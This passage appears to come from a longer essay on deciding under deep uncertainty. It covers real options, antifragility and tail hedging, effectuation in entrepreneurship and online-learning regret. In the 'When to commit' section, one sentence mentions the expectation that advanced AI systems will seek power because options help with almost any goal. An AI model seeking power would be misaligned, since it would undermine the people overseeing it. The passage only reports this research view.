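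V* = F × ε/(ε − 1),

where ε is the positive solution of

½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = ρ.

Here σ is the volatility of the benefits, α is their expected growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. If the benefits could also vanish suddenly, because a rival invents something better, the planner adds the annual chance of that to ρ. These are the results for a discount rate of 2 per cent.

| Volatility | Expected growth of benefits | Annual chance that benefits vanish | Build when benefits reach |
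|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0 | 0 | 2.0 times cost |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 4.0 times cost |
| 14% | 0 | 10% | 1.3 times cost |
| 14% | −5% a year | 0 | 1.2 times cost |

In the first case, the project's benefits only just equal its cost, so it is worth nothing under the usual rule, but the right to build it at any time is worth 25 per cent of the cost. The last two rows show how quickly the case for waiting weakens when rivals can take the benefits away.

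Siddiqui observes that firms usually don't invest until the price of their product is well above its long-run average cost. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory with the record of Canadian copper mines and found that it explained both the timing and the size of their investments in new capacity. Copper is a favourable case, however, because it has a market price and a long record of how much that price varies. The fit also doesn't show that the mining companies calculated option values. A company that simply demanded a very high return before building would also wait, and its investments might look much the same.

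### Building flexibility into a design

Engineers can build options into their designs. The builders of the bridge over the Tagus in Lisbon made it strong enough to carry a second deck for trains, and the railway came many years later. According to *Real Options by Spreadsheet* (de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang, 2006), the government initially had to spend considerably more for this, and designers have lacked an acceptable way to justify such spending.

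Their own example is a multistorey car park, based loosely on one at the Bluewater shopping centre in England. The forecast is for 750 cars on opening day and another 750 within ten years. Each level holds 200 cars, and each space in use earns $10,000 a year. If the forecast is exactly right, the best design has six levels and a net present value of $6.24 million.

De Neufville and colleagues then simulated 2,000 scenarios in which demand varied from year to year and could be up to 50 per cent above or below the forecast. The average value of the six-level design fell to $2.87 million. Although high and low demand were equally likely, low demand reduced the value more than high demand raised it, because a full garage can't earn more from extra drivers, while an empty one still has to cover its costs.

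They also tested a four-level garage with columns strong enough to carry more levels. The owners add a level whenever demand has exceeded capacity for two years in a row. This rule is a signpost and trigger like those in a pathways plan. The worst and best results in the table exclude the most extreme scenarios.

| Millions of dollars | Six levels, fixed | Four levels, expandable |
|---|---|---|
| Initial construction | 22.74 | 14.48 |
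| Average value | 2.87 | 5.12 |
| Worst result | −24.68 | −12.62 |
| Best result | 13.78 | 14.80 |

De Neufville and colleagues put the value of flexibility at $2.25 million, the difference between the two averages. A fairer comparison is with the fixed design that performs best under uncertain demand, which has five levels and averages $2.94 million. The expandable design still gains $2.18 million over that one. Its stronger columns account for only about $0.7 million of the construction cost. It roughly halves the worst loss without lowering the best result. Planners can also seek this kind of lopsided payoff by other means.

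The price of robustness depends on how the expandable garage would perform if the forecast proved right, which these averages don't show. If the forecast were right, the owners would add levels within a few years, at extra cost, and turn some drivers away in the meantime.

Flexibility can also mean giving up economies of scale. Siddiqui describes a power company that needs another 100 megawatts of capacity each year. It can build a 200-megawatt coal plant for $180 million or a 100-megawatt oil plant for $100 million, which is more per megawatt. If the price of oil stays the same, the coal plant's total cost in today's money is $579 million, against $611 million for two oil plants. But if the annual cost of running an oil plant will either rise or fall by half after a year, the company can start with one oil plant and choose the next plant once it knows the price. Its expected cost is then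 $555 million, less than if it starts with the coal plant.

### Valuing options without agreed probabilities

Every average above depends on probabilities that nobody can supply with confidence under deep uncertainty. McDonald and Siegel's rule is especially sensitive to the assumed volatility. Under that rule, an expert who puts volatility at 14 per cent would build once benefits reach twice the cost, while one who puts it at 30 per cent would wait until they reach four times the cost.

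Finance offers a partial solution, which is to value an option by finding a combination of traded assets with the same payoffs, because two things that always pay the same should have the same price. For the plant, Siddiqui combines the option to build with a bet against the price of 8.5 units of the product. The combination is worth the same next year at either price, so it is riskless and should earn the ordinary rate of interest. Solving for the option's value gives 773 again. The method works only if investors trade the product or something that moves with it, and nobody trades a town's future rainfall or the demand for parking at one shopping centre. The analyst also still has to know the two possible prices.

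De Neufville and colleagues replace this method with simulation, partly because financial methods require statistics, such as an asset's volatility, that have no obvious equivalent in engineering. Simulation makes the calculation easier to follow and dispute, but it still relies on assumed probabilities.

Break-even odds, like those for the plant, are particularly useful when an option's cost is known and only its benefit is uncertain. The garage's owners can lose at most about $0.7 million by paying for strong columns they never use. If being able to expand would be worth $7 million when demand is high, the columns are worth buying as long as the chance of high demand is at least 10 per cent. People who disagree about the future of shopping may still agree that the chance is at least that high.

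Planners can also compare designs by their largest regret, which needs no probabilities. By that measure, waiting was the best choice for the plant, as the expandable power station was for the electricity company, provided the planner exercised the option in time.

### When to commit

Keeping options open helps with almost any goal, which is one reason some researchers expect advanced AI systems to seek power. But options cost money, and many expire. *Real Options Analysis* gives the example of a firm that can buy and develop a gas field for $175 million, or pay $20 million for the right to do so in two years. The firm never gets the $20 million back, even if it decides against the field. A firm that bought such rights to every field it might want could run out of money before it developed any.

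Delay is also pointless if the planner won't learn anything. The OECD lists the opportunity to gather new information as a condition for quasi-option value, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. If the company with the plant learned nothing during its year of delay, waiting would be worth 545, less than the 600 from building at once. A company can watch the price of steel while it waits, but some information, such as how hard the ground is, comes only from starting work. Siddiqui notes that it may then be better to begin the first phase early. That is a reason to build something small, such as a trial shaft or a pilot plant.

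Waiting can also be irreversible. Traeger counts both sunk investments and the loss of ice sheets and coral reefs among irreversible changes. A government that delays cutting emissions keeps the option of not spending on new power stations, but it may lose the option of keeping a reef. Both choices have an option value, and the government has to compare them. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that reversibility is a matter of degree, so a planner should ask how much of a change would fade or could be undone, and at what cost. Even where delay preserves options, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back can fail if people are very reluctant to trade benefits now for benefits later.

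Commitment can also change what other people do. Suppose a rival will build its own plant next year if the price rises and the company hasn't yet built, and that two plants would bring the price down from 300 to 200. Waiting is then worth only 273, while building now is still worth 600 if it keeps the rival out. The plant deters the rival partly because it is irreversible. It has no running costs, so if it also has no resale value, the company will keep producing at any price and the rival can't hope to drive it out.

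A government that can drop a carbon tax whenever it likes keeps its own options open, but it gives a firm considering a low-emission power station more reason to wait and see whether the tax survives. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* explains how an event with uncertain long-run effects can set off a slump by making waiting more attractive to many firms at once. The adaptive carbon tax that Robalino and Lempert tested also gives firms some reason to wait, since it would drop back to $100 a ton if the world economy shrank. Announcing the trigger in advance reduces the problem, because a firm can estimate and allow for the chance of a recession more easily than it can guess when a minister will change the policy.

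## Limiting losses while staying exposed to gains

A company that pays $20 million for the right to buy a gas field can lose no more than that on the purchase of the right, however far the price of gas falls, and nothing limits its gain if the price rises. Large price swings therefore make the right more valuable. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, calls anything that benefits from variability *antifragile*. A coffee cup is fragile because variability can only harm it, and variability hardly affects a robust object.

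Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, turned these ideas into properties of a probability distribution. Let x be a result, such as a bank's profit, let Ω be the centre of the distribution, and let K be a breaking point well below the centre. Their measure of harm beyond the breaking point is

ξ = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, for all x below K,

where f(x) is the probability density. Fragility is the rate at which ξ grows as the results below the centre become more spread out. If the results follow a bell curve and K is three standard deviations below the centre, making the curve 20 per cent wider makes ξ almost five times as large. A small mistake about how much the results vary can therefore become a large mistake about the danger.

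An antifragile payoff must gain from a wider spread of good results and have limited losses, so antifragility isn't simply the reverse of fragility. A speculator who borrows heavily may make a fortune in a volatile market, but he is fragile by this definition because he may also lose everything.

### Why one large shock does more harm than two small ones

Suppose harm grows with the square of a shock. One shock of 10 does 100 units of harm, while two shocks of 5 do 25 each, or 50 in total. Over two days, a shock of 10 followed by a quiet day has the same average size as two shocks of 5, but does twice the harm. This is an example of *Jensen's inequality*, which applies to any *convex* function f, meaning one whose graph curves upward:

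average of f(X) ≥ f(average of X).

When harm is the square of the shock, average harm exceeds the harm from the average shock by the variance of the shocks, which here is 25 a day. A planner who works only from the average shock will therefore underestimate the harm. If harm grew in a straight line with the shock, variability would not affect average harm.

The same curve is an advantage when it describes a benefit. *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (2018) gives the example of alternating between 140 and 60 per cent of a standard dose. If a drug's benefit grew with the square of the dose, this would do 16 per cent more good than taking the standard dose every time. Real responses rarely keep curving the same way, so the advantage may disappear at higher doses.

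Losses can also grow faster than the size of the position being sold. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered a trader's unauthorised positions and sold about $70 billion of stock-index futures in three days, which pushed down the price it received. Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, argue that ten sales of $7 billion over several weeks would have caused far smaller losses. If each sale lowered the price in proportion to its size, and the price recovered between sales, the single sale would lose ten times as much as the ten smaller ones combined.

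### Testing for fragility without probabilities

Taleb and Douady imagine a government that expects unemployment of 9 per cent and a deficit of 200 billion. The deficit would be 75 billion if unemployment were 8 per cent and 550 billion if it were 10 per cent. An extra point of unemployment would therefore add 350 billion to the deficit, while a one-point fall would reduce it by only 125 billion.

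Taleb and colleagues measure this imbalance with

H = [f(α − Δ) + f(α + Δ)]/2 − f(α),

where f is the payoff, α is the assumed condition and Δ is a small change in it. For the government's budget balance, H is −112.5 billion. A negative H means that variation around the forecast does more harm than good, and analysts can calculate it without deciding how likely each rate of unemployment is. They can test a bank in the same way. If its official stress test assumes that share prices fall by 15 per cent, they run it again at 10 and 20 per cent and compare the differences.

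The calculation can show correctly how losses curve even if the model behind it gets their size wrong. Taleb and colleagues compare this to measuring a child with an inaccurate tape measure, which gives the wrong height but still shows whether the child is growing. This works only if the model's error doesn't change direction over the range tested. Taleb and colleagues also assume that the distribution of losses has a single peak.

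Taleb and Douady acknowledge that their test can't detect when a model leaves out an important variable, such as the chance that the seller of an option will fail to pay. The test can also miss a sudden failure outside the range tested. If a flood wall holds back every flood up to 2 metres, testing it at 1, 1.3 and 1.6 metres will show no curvature, because none of those floods gets past the wall. Taleb and Douady recommend trying larger shocks as well, but someone has to judge how large a shock is plausible.

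They claim that the test outperforms standard measures of financial risk, but their article doesn't compare how well the methods have performed. The test is easier to defend as a way to rank similar institutions by how badly a larger shock would hurt them. It can't show how much a bank should pay to become less fragile, because that depends on how often large shocks occur.

### The barbell

Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014), in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*, define a *barbell* as a portfolio that combines extreme caution in one part with high risk in the other. Suppose an investor puts 90 per cent of her money in a safe asset that earns nothing and 10 per cent in a bet that pays 15 times the stake with probability p. For each unit of money, her expected result is

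0.9 + 0.1 × 15 × p = 0.9 + 1.5p.

| Probability of winning | Expected result | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 10% |
| 6.7% | 1.00 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.975 | 10% |

The investor knows without a forecast that she can't lose more than 10 per cent. But she can expect a gain only if the probability is above 6.7 per cent, and probabilities that small are hard to estimate.

If the true probability is 10 per cent, staking everything on the bet gives an expected result of 1.5, which is higher than the barbell's. By this measure, the barbell's price of robustness is 0.45, which is very large. But the average means little to someone who can make the bet only once, because staking everything brings a 90 per cent chance of ruin.

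The limit on losses depends on the safe asset keeping its value. Geman and colleagues assume this by measuring wealth in that asset, so inflation or a bank failure could still make the investor poorer. The limit also applies to only one round. If she stakes 10 per cent of her remaining money every year and loses the whole stake ten years in a row, she has lost 65 per cent of the money she started with.

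She can lose much of her money by repeating the bet, even when the odds are good. If the probability of winning is 10 per cent and she wins ten of a hundred rounds, she ends with 48 per cent of her original money. If she had staked 3.6 per cent each time, as the *Kelly criterion* for maximising long-run growth recommends, she would have ended with 2.2 times the original amount. Under the same rule, she would stake nothing if the probability were 5 per cent. So although she can limit her loss in each round without a forecast, she needs one to work out the best stake.

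### What is new, and who takes the losses

Falkenblog's *Taleb Mishandles Fragility* (2012) objects that antifragility is a new word for a familiar idea, since people already talk about lottery tickets and cheap options. Much of this is true. For example, the right to build a power station later is worth more when prices are volatile, for the same mathematical reason that antifragile things gain from volatility. Geman and colleagues trace the idea of dividing a portfolio into two classes of risk to the economist John Hicks in 1939. In the standard theory, however, the investor diversifies the risky part to reduce its variance, while the barbell investor wants it to vary as much as possible. The test for curvature is also more than a new name, because analysts can use it to find dangers that a single stress test would miss.

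A second objection is that a system can benefit from variability at the expense of its parts. Taleb and Douady call natural selection "particularly antifragile" because a volatile environment eliminates species that depend on particular conditions, but the eliminated species don't benefit. Likewise, if 100 inventors each stake their savings on a project with a 10 per cent chance of returning 15 times the money, they can expect a combined gain of 50 per cent, but about 90 of them will lose everything. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance to share the proceeds, which is ordinary diversification. Without such an agreement, an economy could look antifragile while most of the people taking the risks were ruined.

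Losses can also fall on someone who never agreed to bear them. Taleb and colleagues point out that a trader may receive a large bonus when a risky trade succeeds but doesn't have to pay the bank when it fails. The trader's losses are limited because the bank bears the rest. A planner who claims to have limited losses should therefore say whose losses are limited.

### The cost of protection against crashes

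Investors can limit their losses in a stock-market crash by buying *put options*, which give the owner the right to sell at a stated price until a stated date. A put with a stated price well below the market's current level is cheap and usually expires worthless, but can pay many times its cost in a crash. Taleb advises Universa Investments, a firm that sells this kind of protection. AQR, another investment firm, argues that such protection costs too much and prefers *trend-following*, buying assets that have been rising and selling those that have been falling. Both firms have a commercial interest in the dispute.

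Supporters' best example is the crash of 2020. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 34 per cent between 19 February and 23 March, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Empirical Support for Tail Risk Strategies* (2020). Universa reported a return of 3,612 per cent for March. In a letter to investors, it also claimed that a portfolio with a small share invested in its fund had beaten the S&P 500 since March 2008, according to AMWatch's *An AQR warning and a 3,612% return fire up the black swan debate*.

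According to Quiver Quantitative's *Universa Investments*, Universa calculates returns on the capital its positions require, instead of on all the assets it manages. This makes the March figure look more impressive than it is. A gain of 36 on options that cost 1 is a return of 3,600 per cent, but it adds only 36 per cent to the client's portfolio if the options protect a portfolio of 100.

AQR's *Should Your Portfolio Protection Work Fast or Slow?* (2022) reports that regular put buying lost money between 2000 and September 2022, as did an index of tail-hedging funds between 2008 and September 2022. The Irrelevant Investor's *How to Protect Your Portfolio* (2020) cites an earlier AQR finding that puts lost money in every decade of about 35 years of data, despite the crashes of 1987, 2008 and 2020.

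Owning fewer shares is a cheaper way to reduce risk than buying put options. Roni Israelov compared the two approaches using data from July 1986 to May 2016, in a paper summarised by Steve LeCompte, who reviews investment research. An index that bought monthly puts with a strike price 5 per cent below the market returned 2.5 per cent a year, and its largest fall from a peak was 32.1 per cent. A mix of shares and cash with the same return fell by at most 20.9 per cent.

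Wiggins (2019) explains in *Pathetic Protection* that crashes rarely coincide with the dates of put options. If an index rises from 100 to 120 and then falls by 20 per cent, it is at 96, and a put bought at the start that gives the right to sell at 95 pays nothing. Puts also protect poorly against slow declines. AQR found that in the first nine months of 2022 puts reduced an investor's losses by only 3.9 percentage points, while an index of trend-following funds gained 35.6 per cent. Haghani and White (2022) found that over the year to mid-November puts added 2 percentage points to a 15 per cent loss, so whether puts helped or hurt depended on the dates measured.

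Taleb's main reply is that the records are too short. Ilmanen (2012) surveyed the evidence in *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?* and concluded that buying insurance against financial catastrophes brought poor long-run rewards. In a letter to the same journal, Taleb (2013) objected that the survey left out the crash of 1987. He calculated that some options would return 5,000 times their daily cost in an extreme crash, which is about twenty years of premiums. One more crash in a record of a few decades could therefore turn a loss into a profit. Ilmanen replied in print that he had not recommended selling such insurance and had himself reported the sharp losses sellers suffer in bad times.

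The barbell can be hard to judge from a short record. Over 40 independent rounds, a bet with a 10 per cent chance of winning each round has a 22 per cent chance of winning at most twice, while a bet with a 5 per cent chance has a 32 per cent chance of winning at least three times. With one round a year, 40 years of returns would often not be enough to tell the profitable bet from the losing one. This weakens the critics' case, but it weakens the evidence from Universa's record since 2008 even more.

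Recent academic evidence partly supports both sides. In *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025) found that index options bought since 1987 had strongly negative returns on average, even after allowing for their exposure to the market, but that since about 2010 this shortfall has been indistinguishable from zero. They argue that trading became easier and the dealers who sell options now carry less of the risk, so they charge less for bearing it.

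Dew-Becker and Giglio's result is consistent with AQR's finding that put buyers lost money after 2008. Puts gain when shares fall, so their owners should expect to lose money when shares rise, as shares mostly did in that period. The result means that the options were no longer especially overpriced, but an investor who buys them at a fair price still gives up some of the average gain from owning shares.

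### Paying for a favourable payoff

Sellers can charge for limited losses and large possible gains, as they can for anything else buyers want, so a bet with this payoff isn't necessarily profitable on average. In the barbell, a bet that pays 15 times the stake is fairly priced if its chance of winning is one in fifteen, and a seller who knows the odds has no reason to offer better terms. The buyer profits on average only if the bet is underpriced, and she can recognise an underpriced bet only if she estimates the odds better than the seller does.

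An investor may still have good reason to buy protection at a high price. A homeowner usually pays more for fire insurance than his expected loss because he couldn't afford to rebuild without it. Protection is similarly useful to an investor who would have to sell her business after a 30 per cent fall in the market, and less useful to one who could wait for a recovery. The investor also has to be able to afford the protection every year until she needs it. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, ended its protection programme with Universa in October 2019 because of the cost. BSIC, a student investment club, reports an estimate that the programme would have earned the fund about $1 billion in the first quarter of 2020.

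Some favourable payoffs don't have to be bought from a seller. Taleb and Douady's examples include trial and error in which each mistake causes a limited loss and a success could be worth far more. A chef who tries a new dish risks the ingredients and an evening's work, and if customers like it she can serve it for years. Because nobody has set a price on that opportunity, she may get it cheaply. Entrepreneurs can do much the same by risking no more than they can afford to lose.

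## How expert entrepreneurs plan without forecasts

A founder who risks only what she can afford to lose still has to decide what to start. Many business schools teach her to begin with a goal, according to Perry and colleagues (2012). She picks a market, forecasts its growth, then raises the money and hires the people the plan requires. The management scholar Saras Sarasvathy calls this *causation*. In *Causation and Effectuation* (2001), she argued that founders also use *effectuation*, in which they start with what they already have and form their goals as they find out what they can do with it.

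*Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the difference with two fashion designers. One tries to predict next season's tastes, designs clothes to match and then looks for distributors. The other starts by signing exclusive contracts with large distributors, then designs the clothes they have agreed to take. She has less need to predict fashion because she already has buyers. Sarasvathy argues more generally that people don't need to predict what they can control.

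### One venture and five principles

Sarasvathy claims in *Lean Hypotheses and Effectual Commitments* that each of effectuation's five principles reduces or removes the need for prediction. An invented venture shows how the principles work together.

A hospital cook loses her job. She starts from who she is, what she knows and whom she knows, which Sarasvathy calls the *bird-in-hand* principle. She can cook for people with kidney disease, who have to limit salt and potassium. She knows the hospital's dietitians, and her brother runs a café that is empty in the evenings. She could teach classes or write a cookbook, but she decides to deliver meals to patients at home because she can start next week.

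She then decides how much she is willing to lose, her *affordable loss*. She settles on 3,000 from her savings and six months of evenings. That isn't enough to rent a kitchen, so she uses her brother's.

Next she looks for partners who will commit something before she has settled the details. A dialysis clinic offers to pay in advance for 40 meals a week if she freezes them, so that patients can eat during treatment. She had planned to sell fresh meals to people at home but changes the plan because the clinic is ready to pay. Under this *crazy quilt* principle, whoever joins the venture helps decide what it becomes.

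Two months later the café's freezer breaks and she loses a week's meals. She sends the clinic jars of her low-salt sauces instead, and the clinic's kitchen cooks the rest of each meal. The clinic prefers this because it costs less, and two other clinics ask for the sauces. The *lemonade* principle is to make use of surprises, even bad ones.

The cook now has a sauce business she had not thought of when she began, and she never forecast demand for the sauces. The last principle, *pilot in the plane*, is the assumption behind the other four: what people do partly determines the future, so a founder should concentrate on what she can influence.

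Unlike in adaptive planning, a founder using effectuation can change her goal. The Environment Agency can change how it protects London from floods, but it can't decide to do something else instead. The cook can switch from meals to sauces and count the result as a success. Most public planners don't have this flexibility, but it makes her results harder to judge because there is no fixed target to compare them with.

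### Affordable loss against expected return

Suppose the cook had considered building a commercial kitchen for 200,000. If demand for special meals turns out to be strong, the kitchen will be worth 1,000,000, while the small business she can start for 3,000 will be worth 60,000. If demand is weak, both will be worth nothing. For each choice,

expected gain = chance of strong demand × value if demand is strong − cost.

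| Chance of strong demand | Commercial kitchen | Small start |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100,000 | 15,000 |
| 20% | 0 | 9,000 |
| 10% | −100,000 | 3,000 |

A founder who wants the highest expected return should build the commercial kitchen if the chance of strong demand is above 21 per cent, so she needs a fairly good estimate of that chance. The cook doesn't need one, because she can't afford to lose 200,000 at any odds. But if a forecast of strong demand proves right, her price of robustness is 743,000, the difference between a gain of 800,000 and one of 57,000. She may recover some of this by expanding later, unless a rival expands first.

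As *What are the practices of Expert Entrepreneurs?* points out, an affordable loss depends on the person, not the venture. The cook can work it out from her savings and her rent, which she knows much better than she knows the market. But because it doesn't depend on the venture, it can't help her choose between two ventures that both cost 3,000. For that, she has to judge which is more likely to succeed or pick the one she would enjoy more.

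Partners can also pool what they can each afford to lose. Fifty people who could each spare 4,000 could pay for the commercial kitchen. But if the chance of strong demand is only 10 per cent, the kitchen is a bad investment even though none of them would be ruined, because they would lose half their money on average.

### Giving experts and students the same market research

Sarasvathy derived the principles from a study in which successful founders thought aloud while working through ten decisions typical of a new company. In *What Makes Entrepreneurs Entrepreneurial?*, Sarasvathy (2005) reports that there were 30 founders, with companies worth between $200 million and $6.5 billion. Dew and colleagues later compared 27 expert founders with 37 MBA students. Each expert had taken a company public and had spent more than ten years with at least one company he founded. The researchers found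 the experts through a venture capitalist's list of the hundred most successful entrepreneurs and a list of national award winners. All were men aged 40 to 82, and they had started an average of seven companies. The students were aged 26 to 46, and 87 per cent had never started a company.

Every participant had the same task, which was to bring an imaginary product to market. The product was a game about entrepreneurship called Venturing. Participants first suggested who might buy it and how they would find out more. They then received market research and chose customers, prices and ways to sell. The researchers asked them to talk continuously while they made their decisions, because people who explain a decision afterwards can invent a plausible story about it. Coders used the transcripts to count remarks on topics such as costs and partners, and noted whether each person believed the market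 research. Another coder, who did not know the hypotheses, repeated the work, and the average agreement was 0.82.

| | 27 experts | 37 students |
|---|---|---|
| Different markets suggested by the group | 28 | 12 |
| People who said they disbelieved the research | 15 | 2 |
| People who raised costs or the money available | 24 | 16 |
| Remarks about costs or the money available | 108 | 27 |
| Remarks about partnerships | 21 | 5 |

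(A table in the same article gives 14 and 3 for disbelief in the research.) Both groups rarely mentioned gut feeling, so the experts didn't use it as a substitute. *Effectual entrepreneurial expertise* (Sarasvathy, Dew and colleagues, 2007) reports on 27 experts and 37 students given a similar task. Of the experts, 89 per cent used effectuation more often than causation, while 81 per cent of the students did the reverse.

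The two groups clearly approached the task differently, but some of the measures exaggerate the gap. The experts talked more, so they had more chances to mention costs and partners. Dew and colleagues counted references to personal experience as a sign of starting from one's means, but most of the students had no experience of founding a company. Nothing unexpected happened during the task, so it did not test the lemonade principle. Dew and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in age could explain some of the results. In *Microfoundations for New Market Creation* (2018), they repeated the exercise with expert managers, who are a fairer comparison than students, and again reported differences.

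A more basic problem is that the experts came from lists of successful people. If 89 per cent of founders who failed also preferred effectuation, the preference would not explain who succeeds. It could even be harmful. Suppose 5,000 founders ignore market research and 5,000 follow it, and that 1 per cent of the first group and 0.5 per cent of the second build very large companies. Two-thirds of the founders on a list of the most successful will then have ignored market research, even if 80 per cent of all those who ignored it went bankrupt, compared with 50 per cent of those who followed it.

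Experts who distrusted market research had not necessarily given up on prediction. One said he would try to sell the game "Even before I have the machine", and that this would be his market research. He chose this over a survey because he thought it would give him better evidence. If ten customers turned him down, he would have some idea of how the eleventh might respond.

### Investors who preferred control

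Wiltbank, Read and colleagues (2009), in *Prediction and control under uncertainty*, studied both the reasoning and the results of angel investors, wealthy people who put their own money into new companies. The 121 who gave complete answers to the survey had made 1,038 investments. Of the 414 that had ended, 64 per cent had lost money and 20 per cent had returned more than 100 per cent a year.

The investors imagined that they had invented a headset for controlling a computer with eye movements, and rated how far they agreed with statements about what to do next. Six statements were about prediction, such as studying what experts expected of the market. Eight were about control, such as getting people they knew to help, and an investor could score high on both sets.

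Wiltbank and colleagues found that investors with higher control scores had fewer losing investments (p = 0.04, among the 70 investors in that analysis) but not significantly fewer big wins. Investors with above-average prediction scores put twice as much money into each company but did not have significantly more losses or big wins. This is the most direct evidence that control can limit losses without giving up gains, and it would be impressive if it held up.

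I doubt it shows that much. The estimated effect of control on big wins was also negative, though the sample was too small to distinguish it from zero. Relative to how often each outcome occurred, it was about three-quarters as large as the effect on losses. Control-minded investors may therefore have had fewer big wins as well as fewer losses. The analysis adjusted for how many investments each person had made but not for how many had ended, so an investor who held on to struggling companies for longer would have had fewer losses to report. Affordable loss doesn't seem to explain the result either, because investors with high control scores did not make smaller investments.

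The investors also answered the questions after they knew how their investments had turned out. One control statement was that their expertise let them influence an uncertain situation, and people who have lost little money have more reason to agree with that. *Prediction- and Control-Based Strategies in Entrepreneurship* reports an experiment with bets at unknown odds that suggests how strong such an effect could be. After a good outcome, people who had used control methods were more willing to bet than people who had used predictive ones, and after a bad outcome they were less willing.

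### Pooled studies and the trouble with questionnaires

*A meta-analytic review of effectuation and venture performance* (Read, Song and Smit, 2009), one of several reviews that combine results from many studies, pooled data on 9,897 new ventures from articles in one journal and found that three of the principles were associated with better performance. Most of the available research predated a validated questionnaire for effectuation, so the team had to match other measures to the principles. This matters particularly for the bird-in-hand principle, because founders with more experience and better contacts probably do better however they plan.

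Chen, Liu and Chen (2021), in *The effectiveness of effectuation*, also found a positive overall effect. It was stronger in older firms, which is surprising because Wiltbank and colleagues argue for replacing prediction with control mainly in the early stages of a venture. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of decision-making styles*, combined 31 studies with a total sample of 11,600 and found that effectuation and causation were both associated with better performance, effectuation only slightly more strongly. *Effectuation and Causation Decision-Making*, a smaller analysis of 12 studies, found an overall effect of −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. If founders who forecast more also do better, the pooled results give little reason to give up forecasts.

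The questionnaires behind many of these studies measure more than one thing. In *Causation and effectuation processes*, Chandler, Mumford and colleagues (2009) tested a set of questions on two samples of founders. The answers about causation formed a single consistent scale, but those about effectuation split into experimentation, affordable loss and flexibility. Getting commitments from partners belonged to both approaches. Two founders can therefore have the same effectuation score even if one experiments a lot with borrowed money and the other experiments little and risks almost nothing.

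Founders also usually describe their methods after the fact. Someone who abandoned a detailed plan when it failed and someone who never had a plan may both report that they were flexible. A survey of existing companies has the same weakness as a list of famous founders, because it misses companies that have closed.

### Training founders to predict and test

Randomised trials avoid much of this, because chance decides which founders learn a method. In 2020 Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues published a trial with 116 Italian start-ups. All the founders attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether their idea was feasible. The researchers taught half of them to work like scientists by stating a theory of why the idea should succeed, deriving predictions from it and testing them rigorously. The others followed their own intuitions about how to use the feedback.

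Over about a year, the founders with scientific training performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea. In a larger 2024 study of 759 firms in four trials, founders with the training were more likely to abandon their idea altogether, and they tended to change direction once or twice instead of never or repeatedly.

These trials support both prediction and adaptation. The cook, for example, might predict that at least three of the next ten clinics she visits will order, because their own kitchens can't make low-salt food. If none of them orders, she learns that her theory is probably wrong and can look for another. Without a prediction, she could have blamed the refusals on bad luck. Her prediction covers only a few weeks, and she can check it before she spends much. Millner and Heyen's planner also got most of her benefit from short-range forecasts, though that planner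 was adjusting to a target rather than testing a theory.

But the trials don't show that scientific training beats effectuation. Nobody trained the comparison group in the five principles, and those founders may have used all, some or none of them. The training also combined making a theory with testing it, so the results can't show how much each contributed. A trial that taught effectuation to one group and theory-testing to another would be a much better guide for founders.

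### Who makes the forecast instead

In 2015 Richard Arend, Hessam Sarooghi and Andrew Burkemper argued in *Effectuation as Ineffectual?* that effectuation fell short as a theory because its supporters had described what some founders do without adequately explaining or testing when it works. In one of several replies the next year, Vishal Gupta, Todd Chiles and Jeffery McMullen objected that the critics had applied the wrong standard, because effectuation describes how a process unfolds and does not try to predict one variable from another. That is a reasonable defence of effectuation as a description, but anyone who recommends it on the grounds that it leads to fewer failures is making a causal claim and needs the usual evidence for one.

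Even when control works as Sarasvathy describes, someone else often has to make the forecast instead. The cook doesn't have to predict demand for her first meals because the clinic has promised to buy them, but the clinic had to estimate how many patients would eat them. The fashion designer's distributors take on the risk that tastes will change. This can be an improvement, because a clinic knows more about its patients than a cook does, and a partner who has paid in advance has a reason to estimate carefully. That reason is weaker if each partner risks little. The fifty people who could each spare 4,000 for a commercial kitchen might all assume that somebody else had checked the demand for meals.

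Commitments also influence only what people do. A town can't use them to get more rain, but it can pay farmers now for a promise to use less water in a drought. It would still need to know roughly how bad a drought could get, but an error in the rainfall forecast would do less harm.

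## Learning while acting and the regret it costs

A town that pays farmers to save water in a drought can use the farmers' response one year to decide what to offer the next. Planners who face the same kind of decision many times can begin without a forecast and learn from the results. *Online learning*, a branch of machine learning, studies how much they must lose while learning.

Suppose an electricity company has 1,000 rules for deciding how much power to buy for the next day. It follows one rule at a time. Once it has seen the day's demand, it can calculate what every rule would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1. After T days,

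regret = the company's total loss − the total loss of the best single rule.

The best single rule is an easier standard than the perfect foresight in Savage's regret, because it has to stay the same every day. Suppose rule A loses 1 on odd days and nothing on even days, and rule B does the reverse. A company with perfect foresight would switch daily and lose nothing. Either rule alone would lose 5,000 over 10,000 days, so a company that also lost 5,000 would have no regret relative to the best single rule.

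The company could easily do worse. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses a sequence like this one to show that a learner who always follows the rule with the best record can do badly. If the company breaks ties in favour of A, it picks A on day 1 and loses. B is now ahead, so the company picks B on day 2 and loses again, which restores the tie. This repeats, so the company loses on all 10,000 days and its regret is 5,000.

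### Betting on a thousand strategies at once

The standard remedy is to choose at random, increasingly favouring strategies that have done well. *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) credits the *exponential weights* algorithm to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1989, among others. The learner starts by giving every strategy a weight of 1 and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. After seeing the losses, the learner multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is the *learning rate*, and picks again.

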